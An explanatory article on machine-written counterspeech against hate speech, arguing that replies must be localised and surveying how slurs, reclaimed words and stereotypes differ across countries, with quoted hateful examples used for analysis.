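# How slurs and stereotypes differ between countries, and why automatic replies to hate speech must be localised

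## What is counterspeech, and how does a machine write it?

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges hate speech without aggression. Ordinary users write it in comment threads, charities train volunteers to write it, and since about 2019 researchers have built software that drafts it. Because it answers a hateful message instead of removing it, it limits nobody's freedom of speech, and it can also address hostile posts that break no law. Most people who could write counterspeech don't. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 25% of Germans who had seen hate speech online had intervened. The usual argument for letting a machine help is that too few people reply and there are too many hateful posts.

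Hate speech is communication that attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, religion, nationality, sex or sexual orientation. "Every Muslim is a potential terrorist" is an example. A slur is a word that demeans people as members of a group, and the n-word is the best-known example in American English. The sentence about Muslims is hate speech without a slur, and a historian can quote a slur without attacking anyone.

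A stereotype is a belief that attributes a trait to a whole group, for instance that women have an easy life because they stay at home. Some hateful messages state the stereotype openly, and others imply it. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a message wishing death from AIDS on all LGBT people, which assumes that the whole group carries the disease. Researchers write out such an assumption as an implied statement in the fixed form group + relation + trait, which in this case is "LGBT people" + "carry" + "AIDS".

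*NLP for Counterspeech against Hate*, a survey by Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues (2024), gives the most common definition of counterspeech in computing as non-aggressive written feedback that uses credible evidence, factual arguments and alternative viewpoints. Many computing papers call the same thing "counter-narrative". Obermaier and colleagues use a wider definition that includes any direct reply meant to undermine the hate, even an insult. *Empowering NGOs in countering online hate messages*, by Chung, Tekiroğlu and colleagues (2021), compares two replies to a message that the world would be better without Muslims. One points to Muslim doctors, scientists and employers, while the other calls the writer stupid and consigns him to hell. Only the first fits the narrower definition. Calm logic is not enough to make a reply counterspeech either. Bonaldi and colleagues quote a reply to a call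 to kill all Jews that suggests converting them to another religion instead, which disputes the method but not the hatred.

### Ways of replying

The standard list of strategies goes back to Susan Benesch of the Dangerous Speech Project and her co-authors in 2016. Later researchers added questions, and Obermaier and colleagues give empathy a class of its own. A reply to "Every Muslim is a potential terrorist" might take any of these forms:

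| Strategy | What the reply does | How it might run |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | corrects a false claim | "Look at the court figures for this country. Almost no Muslims here have ever faced a terrorism charge." |
| Hypocrisy | points out a contradiction | "You complain when people blame all men for what one man did." |
| Warning of consequences | mentions what the post may cost its writer | "Anyone you ask for a job can read this." |
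| Shared identity | speaks as a member of the writer's own group | "I'm a Catholic from this town too, and I don't recognise my neighbours in this." |
| Denouncing | names the message as hateful | "This is prejudice, and it has no place here." |
| Humour | makes the claim look silly | "My Muslim dentist does scare me, but that's the drill." |
| Empathy | acknowledges a feeling, or reminds the writer of the target's | "The attacks frightened me too. Imagine reading this as a Muslim child." |
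| Question | asks the writer to explain | "Which Muslims do you know, and what have they done?" |

These strategies differ in how much the writer must know about a place. The denunciation would work almost anywhere. The factual reply needs court figures from the right country, and the appeal to shared identity requires some idea of which identities people there share. The list of strategies also varies by place. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) describes one scheme for Bengali and Hindi that includes "shaming and labeling", and another for Hindi and Indian English that omits humour.

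### From message to reply

An automatic system must find a hateful message, work out whom it attacks and what it implies, draft a reply, and either post it or offer it to a person. The platform that Chung and colleagues built for three anti-racist organisations in Britain, France and Italy is now old, but it is easy to understand.

To find hate speech, the platform searched Twitter for about 20 keywords and hashtags in each language, among them #stopIslam and #IslamHorsDEurope. Social scientists and staff of the organisations, who knew which slogans were going round, supplied these terms. Volunteers who tried the platform complained that it missed hateful messages without one of the listed tags. A trained classifier avoids that problem, but its results depend on how people labelled its training texts, and Obermaier and colleagues point out that a comment which counts as hate speech in one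 country may look harmless in another.

The next step is interpretation, and even the list of possible target groups depends on the place. Much of the research uses English messages that attack women, people of colour, migrants, Jews, Muslims and LGBTQ+ people. *Echoes of Norms* (2026), a study of how counterspeech bots influence bystanders, took its hateful messages from the Chinese platform Zhihu, using a corpus arranged by gender, race, region and occupation. A system limited to the English list has no category for contempt towards people from a particular region.

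The evidence is mixed on whether spelling out the implied statement helps. *Is Safer Better?* (2024) reported that replies aimed at the implied statement, or at the hateful part of a message, were better than replies to the whole message. Damo and colleagues then tested four inputs: the message alone, the message with its implied statement, the message with descriptive labels, and all of these together. The labels marked, among other things, how far the stereotype reached (every member of the group, most members, or the group by its very nature) and what kind of trait it assigned, such as criminality or being an economic burden. Native speakers rated the best model's replies to 25 messages in each language on a scale from 1 to 5. In English, the average was 3.89 for the message alone, 3.64 with the implied statement, 4.53 with the labels, and 4.63 with everything. Ratings in Spanish and Italian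 showed the same jump with the labels.

So naming the premise had little effect, while describing the generalisation had a large one. But the test used only 25 messages, and human annotators supplied the labels, which a working system would have to infer. Even people find this hard. The annotators' agreement on whether a message contained a stereotype at all was only about 0.54 in English and 0.55 in Italian, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

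For drafting, the 2021 platform did not generate any text. It held pairs of hateful messages and replies that the organisations' own people had written, about 6,000 in English, 5,000 in French and 3,000 in Italian. It gave each word a weight,

weight = (frequency of the word in this text) × (a measure of its rarity across all texts),

so that in a collection about Islam the word "Muslims" would count for little and a rarer word for more. Each text thus became a list of numbers, a vector. The platform compared the vector of the new message with the stored ones, by the cosine of the angle between them, and displayed the replies from the four closest pairs. Such a system cannot invent a fact, and each reply holds whatever its author knew about the place. But the platform sorted its material by language and had no sorting by country. A message from Brussels or Montreal would have drawn on the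 same French replies as one from Paris.

When a language model writes new text, its knowledge of a place has to come from the training data or the prompt. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports that most such systems work mainly from the hateful message and take little account of the conversation around it or the person who wrote it. Bonaldi and colleagues report that, without specific instructions, models fall back on general strategies such as denouncing. Denouncing is also the strategy that requires the least local knowledge.

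A model needs the right facts to write a factual reply. In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026) supplied them through fact-checking articles, reports from charities, or both. One of their test messages complains that Canada is about to outlaw protests against LGBTQ people. The matching article explains that this was a provincial bill in Ontario that would let the attorney general temporarily forbid acts of intimidation within 100 metres of certain properties. Rebutting that message requires knowing which legislature was considering the bill and what the bill said.

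The last step is to post the reply or hand it to a person. Volunteers on the 2021 platform edited a suggestion and posted it themselves. When Chung and colleagues tested this with 112 volunteers, editing a suggestion took two to five minutes on average, depending on the country, while writing a reply from scratch took about eight. In the newer study by Martone and colleagues, 23 fact-checkers and charity workers from four countries revised 324 drafts and judged about 40% good enough to leave unchanged. The drafts came from GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models have long surpassed it, so the figure is a poor guide to the best machine drafts today. Bonaldi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a human check was necessary because models invented facts and produced abusive text. In September 2026, despite better models, Damo and colleagues still held that language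 models should not do this work on their own.

People who write counterspeech professionally also consider information outside the message. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, held focus groups with five charities that deal with online abuse of women. Before choosing a reply, participants wanted to know when the post went up, how many people had shared it, how many followers its writer had and how well he seemed to know his target. The researchers recommend that developers work with such groups to compile local resources for educating bystanders and supporting the target. For example, a helpline in another country would be no use to her.

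### The claim that replies must be local

Local knowledge can enter at each of these steps. In their list of open challenges, Bonaldi and colleagues argue that systems need it, because hate speech is "not only linguistically, but also culturally specific" and therefore requires culturally specific responses. They point out that the same Spanish words can be discriminatory in one country but not in another, and that the same group can face different stereotypes in different places because of each place's history.

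Differences in slurs and stereotypes between countries don't by themselves show that replies must be localised. If a plain "nobody deserves to be spoken of like this" does as much good in Lima as in Madrid, these differences are a problem for detecting hate speech but hardly one for replying to it. The argument is strongest for replies that rebut a stereotype with evidence, because different stereotypes call for different evidence. For other replies, one would have to show that systems misread or wrongly answer messages from other countries, and that readers notice or care when a reply doesn't fit. The survey, which reviewed 43 studies, includes no experiment on either point and presents the matter as future work.

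### Translation and localisation

Localisation means fitting a system's reading of a message, and its reply, to the words, stereotypes, facts and norms of a particular place. Translation is not enough, because it only carries a text from one language into another. The reply about the Ontario bill, even in flawless Spanish, would still be about Ontario and would not answer a reader in Bogotá who is angry about a Colombian law. Localisation can also matter when no translation is needed, since a system built in Spain may still get its answer to a message from Mexico wrong.

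Bonaldi and colleagues use an example to show how human editors improve a machine's draft, but it also illustrates a problem with translating replies. The machine wrote that hate crimes had gone down since 2014. The editors changed this to say that hate crimes had almost doubled, and specified that the victims were queer people. Neither version names a country. A translator would keep the figure, which might well be false in the new country.

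Translation can also damage the message before anyone replies to it. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity warn that sarcasm, coded language and the slurs of a particular community may become harmless text when translated. The data of Damo and colleagues, whose Spanish and Italian messages are human translations of English ones, may show a similar effect. Annotators classed 41 of the English messages as implicit hate, 73 of the Italian and 167 of the Spanish. Either the translations softened the wording or the Spanish annotators judged implicit hate differently, and with only three annotators per language we cannot tell which.

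For a long time, researchers had little data in languages other than English. The table of datasets in the 2024 survey has 20 entries, 15 of them in English only. The other five cover French, Italian or Spanish. One of the Italian datasets contains only 81 replies, and one of the Spanish datasets contains only 238, all machine-written. The table lists each dataset's language but not its country.

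In 2026, Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity reviewed six counterspeech datasets, which together add Basque, Hindi and Bengali to the languages covered. Their count is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because they looked specifically for multilingual work. Two of the six datasets are translations of English originals, and "Indian English" is the only entry that ties a language to a country. Datasets for detecting hate speech cover many more languages. The same survey lists 24 of them, one of which covers 15 African languages.

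New datasets take time to change a field. In 2025, Dinkar and colleagues reviewed 74 counterspeech studies. Nearly half reused existing data, and two thirds of those drew on CONAN, a family of datasets that began in 2019 with replies to anti-Muslim messages in English, French and Italian. About 43% of the reviewed work did not identify which group the hateful messages attacked.

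## How can one word be a slur in one country and harmless in another?

The differences between Spanish-speaking countries that Bonaldi and colleagues mention can arise in several ways. A word may have an extra meaning in one country, or mean the same thing in two countries but be stronger in one. People in one region may favour an insult that people elsewhere hardly use. The target group may have reclaimed a slur, or a polite word may have become rude in one country but not yet in another. A good dictionary helps with only some of these differences.

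### How meanings diverge

The Spanish verb "fregar" means only "to scrub" in Spain, but in Ecuador it can also mean "to annoy" or "to have fun". Castillo-López, Riabi and Seddah (2023), in *Analyzing Zero-Shot transfer Scenarios across Spanish variants for Hate Speech Detection*, give the example "Anda a tu casa a fregar", which in Spain means "go home and scrub the dishes". An Ecuadorian would mostly take it to mean "go home and have some fun" or "go home and annoy someone else".

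The sentence contains no slur on either reading. The Spanish reading is sexist because it relies on the stereotype that housework is for women. Even in Spain, the sexism depends on the speaker addressing a woman, which the grammar doesn't show. The Ecuadorian reading isn't certain either, because "fregar" can also mean "to scrub" in Ecuador. An Ecuadorian could therefore use the sentence to insult a woman just as a Spaniard would.

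A dictionary is less useful for "tonta", the feminine of "idiot", because the word has the same meaning in Spain and Latin America. Castillo-López and colleagues nevertheless consider it much more aggressive in Spain. This is their own judgement, which they illustrate with one tweet. A classifier trained on tweets from Spain gave the word great weight in that tweet, while one trained on Latin American tweets gave it almost none. One tweet is weak evidence for a claim about all of Latin America, and the researchers acknowledge that treating Latin American Spanish as a single variety is a simplification.

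They also found insults that appeared in only one half of their data. "Cerda" ("pig", in the feminine) appeared only in the misogyny tweets from Spain. "Vieja" ("old woman"), which Mexicans use to refer to women, sometimes with contempt, appeared only in the Latin American ones. A word's absence from a few thousand tweets doesn't show that people in that region wouldn't understand it, and some of the Mexican tweets came from a keyword search for sexist language, which may have affected which words turned up. Still, a list of insults compiled in Madrid could miss "vieja", and a Mexican list applied in Spain could flag ordinary remarks about old women.

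Only some of these insults are slurs in the strict sense. In *The Social Life of Slurs*, Nunberg (2016) distinguishes words for a whole group from words used to accuse a person of something, and offers a test. "Toadies are obsequious" sounds redundant because obsequiousness is part of what "toady" means. "The boches are cruel", which uses the First World War slur for Germans, doesn't sound redundant, and a speaker can use the word while denying that Germans are cruel. By this test, "tonta" and "cerda" are insults for a particular woman, while "vieja", where it refers to women in general, is closer to a slur. Words can move from one class to the other. Nunberg notes that "bitch" has long meant an unpleasant woman but has become a dismissive word for all women in part of hip-hop culture. A similar change could happen in one country and not in its neighbour.

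A word can become a racial slur when another language borrows it. Arabic "kafir" means an unbeliever, and the South African slur for Black people derives from it. Even the religious sense is not always neutral. In *Mean and Nasty Talk*, Bach counts the English word "infidel" among slurs for groups.

Nunberg discusses a similar case, the Gaelic name "Sassenach" for the English, in more detail. Eighteenth-century Gaelic speakers probably associated the word with arrogance and cruelty, but they had no other name for the English and would have used it in praise too. English-speaking Scots and Irish then adopted it even though they already had "Englishman", so choosing "Sassenach" meant siding with the Gaelic speakers and their grievances. Nunberg imagines a character in James Joyce's *Ulysses* remarking that the Sassenach have always treated the Irish decently. He might be sincere if he said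 it in Irish, but almost everyone would hear irony if he said it in English.

A word can also be derogatory to some people in a country and harmless to others. In San Francisco, according to Nunberg, "techie" is a derogatory word for the overpaid workers who drive up rents. Americans also disagreed for years about "redskin". The owners of the Washington Redskins football team called the name a tribute to Native American bravery, and polls suggested that most Americans agreed. Opponents found it condescending. In 2014 the US trademark board cancelled the team's trademark, ruling that the word offended a substantial part of the people it named. Nunberg was the linguistic expert for the Native Americans who brought that case, so he was not a neutral observer. The team dropped the name in 2020.

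### Reclaimed use

Members of a target group sometimes take over a slur and use it among themselves, in defiance or affection. Examples are "queer" and, among some African Americans, the n-word. *Slurring Words* (Anderson and Lepore, 2011) points out that outsiders usually can't use the word this way, though they could if it had simply acquired a second, friendly meaning. The paper also notes that a vocal part of the African American community objects to every use of the n-word, even friendly ones.

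Communities also differ in how far they let outsiders use reclaimed slurs. Hom (2025) writes in *Inflammatory Content* that the gay community deliberately opened "gay" to everyone. People he consulted also told him that members of some Latino communities use the reclaimed n-word with African Americans without giving offence, which he explains by their shared experience of the racism behind the word. This permission is specific to particular communities, and there is no reason to expect it to hold in another country where people know the word only from films and songs.

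Reclaimed words are a known problem for moderation. In *Who Owns a Word?* (2017), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Facebook frequently removed posts containing "dyke", a slur against lesbians that many lesbians have reclaimed. A counterspeech system that treats the word the same way would reply to lesbians with warnings about homophobia.

### Change over time

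Anderson and Lepore note that African Americans once used "colored" for themselves. The word later became offensive. "Negro" gave way to "black" and "African American", and "Oriental" to "Asian". According to Nunberg, such changes begin when a group or its supporters promote a new word, which at first sounds like a political statement. Once most people have adopted it, anyone who still uses the old word seems to be making a point.

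He traces the English words for gay people this way. In the 1920s most Americans had only slang such as "fairy", because "homosexual" was a clinical term. He searched a newspaper archive and found 9 articles containing "homosexual" from the 1920s, 118 from the 1940s and 18,139 from the 1980s. By then "gay" was replacing it, and today "homosexual" can sound hostile. Countries can go through such changes at different times, so a speaker who learned a word abroad or from old books may be using the polite word of another place or decade.

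The idea of a slur has also changed over time. Nunberg found the phrase "racial slur" only 17 times in American newspapers and magazines before 1960, when it usually meant a disparaging remark rather than a particular word. He found it 2,015 times in the 1980s. He says most other languages still have only broader terms for any derogatory word, such as Italian "spregiativo". Researchers who ask annotators in several countries whether a text contains a slur may therefore be asking them slightly different questions.

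### What makes a word a slur?

Philosophers agree about many of these facts but not about how to explain them. The main dispute is whether the offence comes from what a slur means. In *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity*, Jeshion (2025) reports that the philosophers Una Stojnić and Ernest Lepore distinguish "content" views, on which a slur encodes or conveys a demeaning message, from views on which the offence has another source.

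*The Semantics of Racial Epithets* (Hom, 2008) defends a content view, on which a slur expresses a complicated property determined by the stereotypes and discriminatory practices of racist institutions. In Hom's example, a slur for Chinese people means roughly "someone who ought to face higher college admission standards and exclusion from management, because of being devious and so on, all because of being Chinese". Nobody deserves such treatment for such a reason, so the word applies to nobody, and anyone who calls a person by it says something false. This gives a simple account of what is wrong with racist statements, which is that they are untrue.

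Nunberg objects that this is not how people use such words. A man who uses a slur for the owners of a Chinese restaurant when telling his wife he will pick up dinner there is not claiming anything about what Chinese people are like or deserve. The theory would also make some false denials true. If a slur for Jews applies to nobody, a concentration camp commandant who used the slur to testify that he had never killed any would be telling the truth.

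If the insult were an ordinary part of a slur's meaning, "not" should cancel it, but saying that someone is not a "boche" still disparages Germans. Hom replies that a listener has to sort people by the racist's category to understand the sentence, and that the speaker signals approval of sorting them that way. Both can offend even when the sentence denies that the category fits.

Anderson and Lepore draw the opposite conclusion from such cases. They argue that quotation should neutralise a word's meaning, yet newsreaders say "the n-word" even when plainly reporting someone else's speech, so the offence can't come from the meaning. On their theory, a slur is a prohibited word that otherwise means the same as the neutral name for the group, and using it offends people who care about the prohibition. The target group usually imposes the prohibition, though not every attempt works. When Jesse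 Jackson proposed in 1988 that people stop using "black", many African Americans had good associations with the word and kept using it. Reclaimed use is an exemption from the prohibition for members of the group, much as sanctions against a country usually exempt medical supplies.

However, a ban on a word still needs explaining. Anderson and Lepore say that words become prohibited for various reasons, including a history of abuse, the wishes of the group and who introduced the word. Those reasons seem to account for much of what other theories attribute to meaning or to speakers. A word can also be used in a clearly racist way without being prohibited, as when American racists use "Monday" as a code word for Black people, an example Hom discusses.

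Nunberg agrees with Anderson and Lepore that a slur means no more than the neutral word, but he traces the offence to the people who use it. In his words, "slurs are derogative because they're the words that racists use". He compares this to a university dean who warns that scholars who neglect research "ain't gonna get tenure". "Ain't" means the same as "isn't", but by choosing it the dean talks like a plain-speaking ordinary man and suggests that the point is obvious. Likewise, someone who says "boche" instead of "German" talks like people known to despise Germans. The effect depends on listeners knowing that another word was the normal one, and that the people who prefer this one have a distinct attitude to the group.

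Two other accounts focus on the speaker's state of mind. Camp (2013), in *Slurring Perspectives*, argues that a slur presents its content from a perspective that is hard for a listener to dislodge. This perspective is a general way of thinking about the group and need not include any particular belief or feeling. Jeshion emphasises contempt, and writes in earlier work quoted by Nunberg that slurs signal that their targets are "unworthy of equal standing or full respect as persons".

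The hippies of the 1960s are a difficult case for the contempt theory, because they called Black people "spades" without seeing themselves as contemptuous. The novelist Ken Kesey described the word as a term of endearment. Nunberg reports that many Black people still found it condescending, and one critic complained that the hippies liked them only for their music and their marijuana. Camp's theory fits this case better, because a romantic picture of Black outsiders is also a perspective. Nunberg objects that identifying with a group matters more than having a perspective on the people the slur describes. He argues that a person can correctly use a Jewish slur for gentile women without any particular view of gentile women, but not without identifying with Jews.

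### What happens at a border

Apart from Nunberg's discussion of "Sassenach", these theories mostly concern American English, and their authors say little about travel between countries. But each implies something about it:

| Theory | Source of the offence | When the word arrives in another country |
|---|---|---|
| Hom | a meaning fixed by discriminatory institutions | its meaning differs if it answers to different institutions there |
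| Anderson and Lepore | a prohibition | it is harmless unless people there also object to it |
| Nunberg | the known attitudes of the people who use it | it depends on who uses it there, and on whether another word is normal |
| Camp | a perspective on the group | it offends if speakers there link it to a demeaning way of thinking |
| Jeshion | contempt | it offends if speakers there use it to express contempt |

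"Sassenach" separates these predictions fairly well. Hom's original theory has trouble with the word because it relies on institutions that discriminate against the target, and Gaelic institutions hardly did that to the English. Hom later widened the theory to cover social ideologies and practices in general. But hostility to the English was just as common among Gaelic speakers, who could still use the word in praise, so hostility alone can't explain why the word narrowed when it entered English. Prohibition could explain it only if somebody had banned the word, and nothing in the story suggests that anyone did. Camp and Jeshion can say that English speakers borrowed the attitude along with the word, but they would also have to explain why the attitude stuck to it more firmly in English. Nunberg's answer is that English already had "Englishman". But he chose the example himself, and it is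 a mild word from a distant time, so it doesn't show that his theory works as well for the n-word.

His account also implies that a borrowed name should become more derogatory where a neutral one already exists than where none does. This could be checked in other languages, possibly with the Arabic word for an unbeliever and its South African descendant. The test would require knowing what other names South Africans had for the same people in each period, and who avoided the word.

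"Tonta" may be a stronger insult in Spain than in Latin America, and theories of slurs suggest different reasons why. It is not strictly a slur, but Hom's wider theory also covers other pejoratives. He links a word's force to the severity of the discrimination behind it, so if "tonta" is harsher in Spain, we would expect harsher treatment of women there, or at least a harsher stereotype about their intelligence. Anderson and Lepore suggest that a word becomes less offensive as fewer people object to it, which would mean that more people object to "tonta" in Spain. Nunberg treats the insult as part of the word's meaning in both places, so any difference in strength would have to come from who says it and in what circumstances.

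These explanations conflict, so we could use evidence to choose between them, but we lack good evidence that the difference exists. A proper test would have women in Madrid, Quito and Mexico City rate the same sentences, and would record how often they hear the word and from whom.

### Has an outsider who doesn't know the meaning used a slur?

Suppose an exchange student learns an ethnic slur from a film, mistakes it for the group's ordinary name, and uses it in a friendly remark. Is the word still a slur when he says it?

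Hom's theory implies that the student has expressed the slur's meaning whether he knows it or not, because society determines that meaning. Hom argues that people can use a slur competently while knowing almost nothing about its content, just as they can talk competently about water without knowing any chemistry. He concedes that water and slurs differ in important ways and that the comparison needs a substantial argument of its own.

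Anderson and Lepore reach the same answer with a different argument. They consider a speaker who knows no other word for a group, bears its members no ill will, and uses the slur only to compliment them. They hold that his words are still offensive, even if his audience recognises the compliment. In their view, he has broken a rule, and not knowing the rule doesn't make his words inoffensive.

Nunberg's theory suggests the opposite. The student thought the slur was the normal word. He didn't choose it over a neutral one, so he wasn't siding with the people who use it. Nunberg writes that someone who doesn't know that "redskin" is derogatory lacks knowledge of English, not of racism. But he doesn't think good intentions settle the matter. The football team's supporters meant "redskin" respectfully but, in his view, were still repeating a condescending picture of Native Americans that they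 had absorbed from Westerns. An exchange student has absorbed less of that tradition, though someone who learns a word from films may have picked up more of it than he realises.

Separating the word, the act and the reaction resolves part of the disagreement. *Pejorative Language*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a speaker can slur people without anyone taking offence. A speaker at a Ku Klux Klan rally derogates Black people even if none are there to hear it. People can also take offence when nobody has slurred them. Bolinger, in *The Pragmatics of Slurs*, distinguishes whether offence is warranted, whether it is rational and whether anyone feels it. If a student who is new to a language uses a slur unknowingly, a listener who doesn't know the student is new has good reason to be offended, even if the student has done nothing to deserve it.

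A Mandarin speaker can cause offence without using any slur. The common Mandarin word for "that" (那个), also used as a filler like English "uh", sounds like the n-word. Stojnić and Lepore explain the offence by saying that sounds themselves trigger bad associations, whatever the speaker meant. Hom answers that Mandarin speakers say the word constantly, almost never in connection with the English slur. He thinks an American audience becomes uneasy because some people do use innocent-sounding words as a cover for racism. That suspicion makes sense when an American with no reason to speak Mandarin keeps repeating the word, but it makes very little sense when two people from Beijing are talking to each other.

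A platform that is searching for a word may only need to know that the student used it, but anyone replying to him also needs to know what he meant by it. He didn't know what the word meant, so accusing him of contempt would be false, while explaining the meaning would be useful. The same explanation wouldn't help if he had already known the meaning and chosen the word because of it.

### What a system must know besides the word

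Hom says that how a listener takes the n-word depends on facts such as whether the speaker and the hearer belong to the group, what the speaker believes, how well the two know each other, the century and the country. The word is likely to cause anger or fear when an outsider biased against Black people says it, but it may create solidarity between two friends from the group. Hom lists these facts to criticise Stojnić and Lepore's theory, which he thinks would need an endless number of such facts, including whether the hearer had skipped lunch. Software can't know all of this, but the examples above show that the place, the speaker, the addressee and the date matter a good deal.

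A tweet's location is only a rough guide to what a word in it means. Castillo-López and colleagues collected tweets about immigrants from within 520 kilometres of Madrid and within 1,200 kilometres of a point in southern Ecuador, labelling the first group European and the second Latin American. The second area includes parts of Ecuador, Peru and Colombia, so the label can't show which of these countries a word belongs to. People also may not have learned their Spanish in the place they are writing from. If an Ecuadorian living in Madrid tells a friend from home to go and "fregar", the word probably has its Ecuadorian meaning.

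Whether "dyke" is a slur or a greeting depends on who is talking to whom, which is hard to know because people seldom state their sexuality or ethnicity in a post. A system that guesses will sometimes be wrong about the people it is meant to protect. Earlier messages between the speaker and the addressee may help, since they can show whether the addressee took the word as a joke last time.

Slur lists go out of date. Nunberg observes that young people often coin slurs to set themselves apart from their elders, and that a large share of the slurs in use at any time are short-lived. A list that was accurate for Mexico five years ago will probably include words that hardly anyone says now and lack those that Mexican teenagers have coined since.

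## Why does the same group face different stereotypes in different countries?

*Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026) gives "Mexicans are lazy and don't get far" as an example of a stereotype that people recognise in the United States but not in the Netherlands or China. The sentence contains no slur and means the same in Dutch or Chinese as in English. A Dutch reader would see that it insults Mexicans, but few Dutch people have grown up hearing it. The United States has a long border with Mexico, took much of Mexico's land in a war in the 1840s, and employs millions of Mexican workers.

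Most of the research on differences between countries asks people which stereotypes are common around them, partly because they may be too embarrassed to admit to their own. The results therefore show which stereotypes the readers of a hateful message are likely to have heard before, but not how many of those readers believe them.

### Warmth and competence

The best-known general theory is the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and other psychologists first tested in the United States. In this model, people ask whether an unfamiliar group intends to harm them, which determines how warm the group seems, and whether it is able to, which determines how competent it seems. According to the model, people see a group as cold if it competes with them for jobs or public money, and as competent if it has high status.

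| Position of the group | Stereotype | Typical feeling | Example from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| high status, not a competitor | competent and warm | admiration | the middle class |
| high status, competitor | competent but cold | envy | Asian Americans |
| low status, not a competitor | warm but incompetent | pity | elderly people |
| low status, competitor | cold and incompetent | contempt | homeless people |

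Two tendencies could each explain why a group's position in society affects its reputation. People like to think that society is fair, so they assume that those at the top have earned their place. They also tend to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. Either way, a group that is rich in one country and poor in another should have a different reputation in each.

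Cuddy, Fiske and colleagues tested the model on 1,028 people, mostly students, in ten countries outside the United States (*Stereotype content model across cultures*, 2009). They asked 755 of these people, in seven EU countries, to rate the 15 nations then in the Union according to the general European view instead of their own. The participants rated Germany and Britain as highly competent but cold, and Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain as warm but less competent. In Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea, one set of students listed the groups in their own society and another set rated them.

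Status predicted competence in every country, with correlations from 0.63 in France to 0.87 in Spain and Hong Kong, where 1 is a perfect match. Competition predicted coldness much less well, so this half of the model is a weak guide to any particular country. The correlation between competition and warmth averaged −0.25 in Europe and was practically zero in France, the Netherlands and Britain. The researchers suspect that their questions about competition for limited resources didn't suit partners in the same union. But the correlations were also modest in East Asia, between −0.15 and −0.39, even though students there rated groups from their own society.

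The link between status and competence also varies between countries. *Mapping Ethnic Stereotypes and Their Antecedents in Russia* found that status was the best predictor of ethnic stereotypes in Russia, but noted that people there and in other post-communist states connect status less closely with competence. *Social–Structural Antecedents Come Forward to Elicit Envy to Distant Out-Groups* mentions the socialist organisation of those societies as a proposed explanation.

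The same group can be rated differently on warmth and competence in different countries. In the American data, Christians are among the admired groups, rated both warm and competent. Students in Hong Kong rated Christians as clearly warmer than they were competent, as they did children, janitors and the elderly. Part of this difference may reflect how people in East Asia rate groups in general. None of the three East Asian samples produced a cluster of groups high on both scales, and students there did not even rate students above the average group. Cuddy and colleagues link this to cultural norms of modesty.

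For someone writing counterspeech, the model's main limitation is that it predicts how warm and competent a group will seem, but not what people will accuse it of. People may see two groups as cold and incompetent but call one criminals and the other benefit cheats. Explaining the particular accusation requires knowing the country's history.

### Anti-Muslim prejudice in eight European countries

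In 2017 and 2018, the EU-funded Counter-Islamophobia Kit project studied hostility to Muslims in Belgium, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Portugal and the United Kingdom. *Workstream 2* (Law, Easat-Daas and Sayyid, 2018) lists the ten dominant narratives the project found, in order of prevalence. The most common narrative is that Muslims are a threat to security. The next four are that they cannot assimilate, that there will soon be too many of them, that they want to Islamise Europe, and that they endanger local, national and European identity. The claim that they oppress women is in the lower half of the list, and the claim that they are homophobic is last.

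This order calls for some caution. According to Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the findings come from fieldwork with 272 politicians, officials, activists, journalists, artists and academics, and from published texts and social media. They show what such people encounter, which may differ from what the public believes. In *Workstream 2*, the project's report on France, Bila (2018) concedes that the report's ranking of replies to these narratives may seem "subjective and impressionistic".

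The ranking also pools the eight countries. Respondents in all of them confirmed that suspicion about security affects every discussion of Muslims, so the countries share the leading narrative but differ in what people connect with it. In Portugal, the national story includes the Reconquista, the medieval Christian conquest of Muslim-ruled Iberia, and presents Muslims as the "historical enemy". Some Portuguese opponents of Islamophobia therefore want to change how schools teach history. Czech populists combine hostility to Muslims with hostility to the EU, elites and migration. In Hungary, the government itself spread anti-Muslim narratives, and all the opposition to them came from other parties, the media and civil society.

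These differences affect how people can reply to hate speech. Someone in Britain can answer a claim about Muslims by mentioning a Muslim doctor or neighbour, and many readers will have one too. Very few Muslims live in the Czech Republic, so most Czech readers have no Muslim acquaintance to compare with what politicians say. In 2017, a Hungarian would have had trouble finding an official statement against anti-Muslim hatred to cite.

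### The French case

Anti-Muslim prejudice in France is largely prejudice against people of North African descent. Laurent (2020), in *Hatemeter Project*, describes two main forms of it on Twitter. One is impersonal and relies on negative stereotypes about North African origins and culture. The other is harassment of individual Muslims who appear in the media. Harassers usually notice a religious sign such as a veil, then accuse its wearer first of trying to convert people, then of extremism, and finally of sympathising with terrorists. Some of the people Laurent's team interviewed had received death threats or found their home addresses on harassers' pages.

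Bila traces the background to labour migration. North Africans began to arrive in large numbers in 1914, and until the early 1970s French media and politicians presented Muslims mainly as immigrant workers. These workers lived apart from the majority in slums and hostels on the edges of industrial cities, and the public seldom heard about them. The Algerian war of independence, which began in 1954, brought them to public attention. Under censorship, most newspapers avoided the word "war" and wrote of "events" or "pacification operations". On 17 October 1961, Algerians in Paris demonstrated against a curfew imposed on them, and the police responded with deadly violence. Several newspapers, most of them on the right, repeated the official version and wrote of "Muslim terrorism", forty years before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

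Unemployment rose after the 1970s oil crisis. The French government suspended labour immigration in 1974 and began paying immigrants to leave in 1977. The left reversed much of this policy after winning the 1981 election, then tightened controls again in 1983. By then North African immigration was a major political issue, and journalists were writing about welfare abuse and violent suburbs. The stereotype content model would predict something like this, since workers recruited before the crisis looked like competitors once unemployment rose. But the model wouldn't predict the accusation of terrorism, which owes more to the Algerian war and recent attacks.

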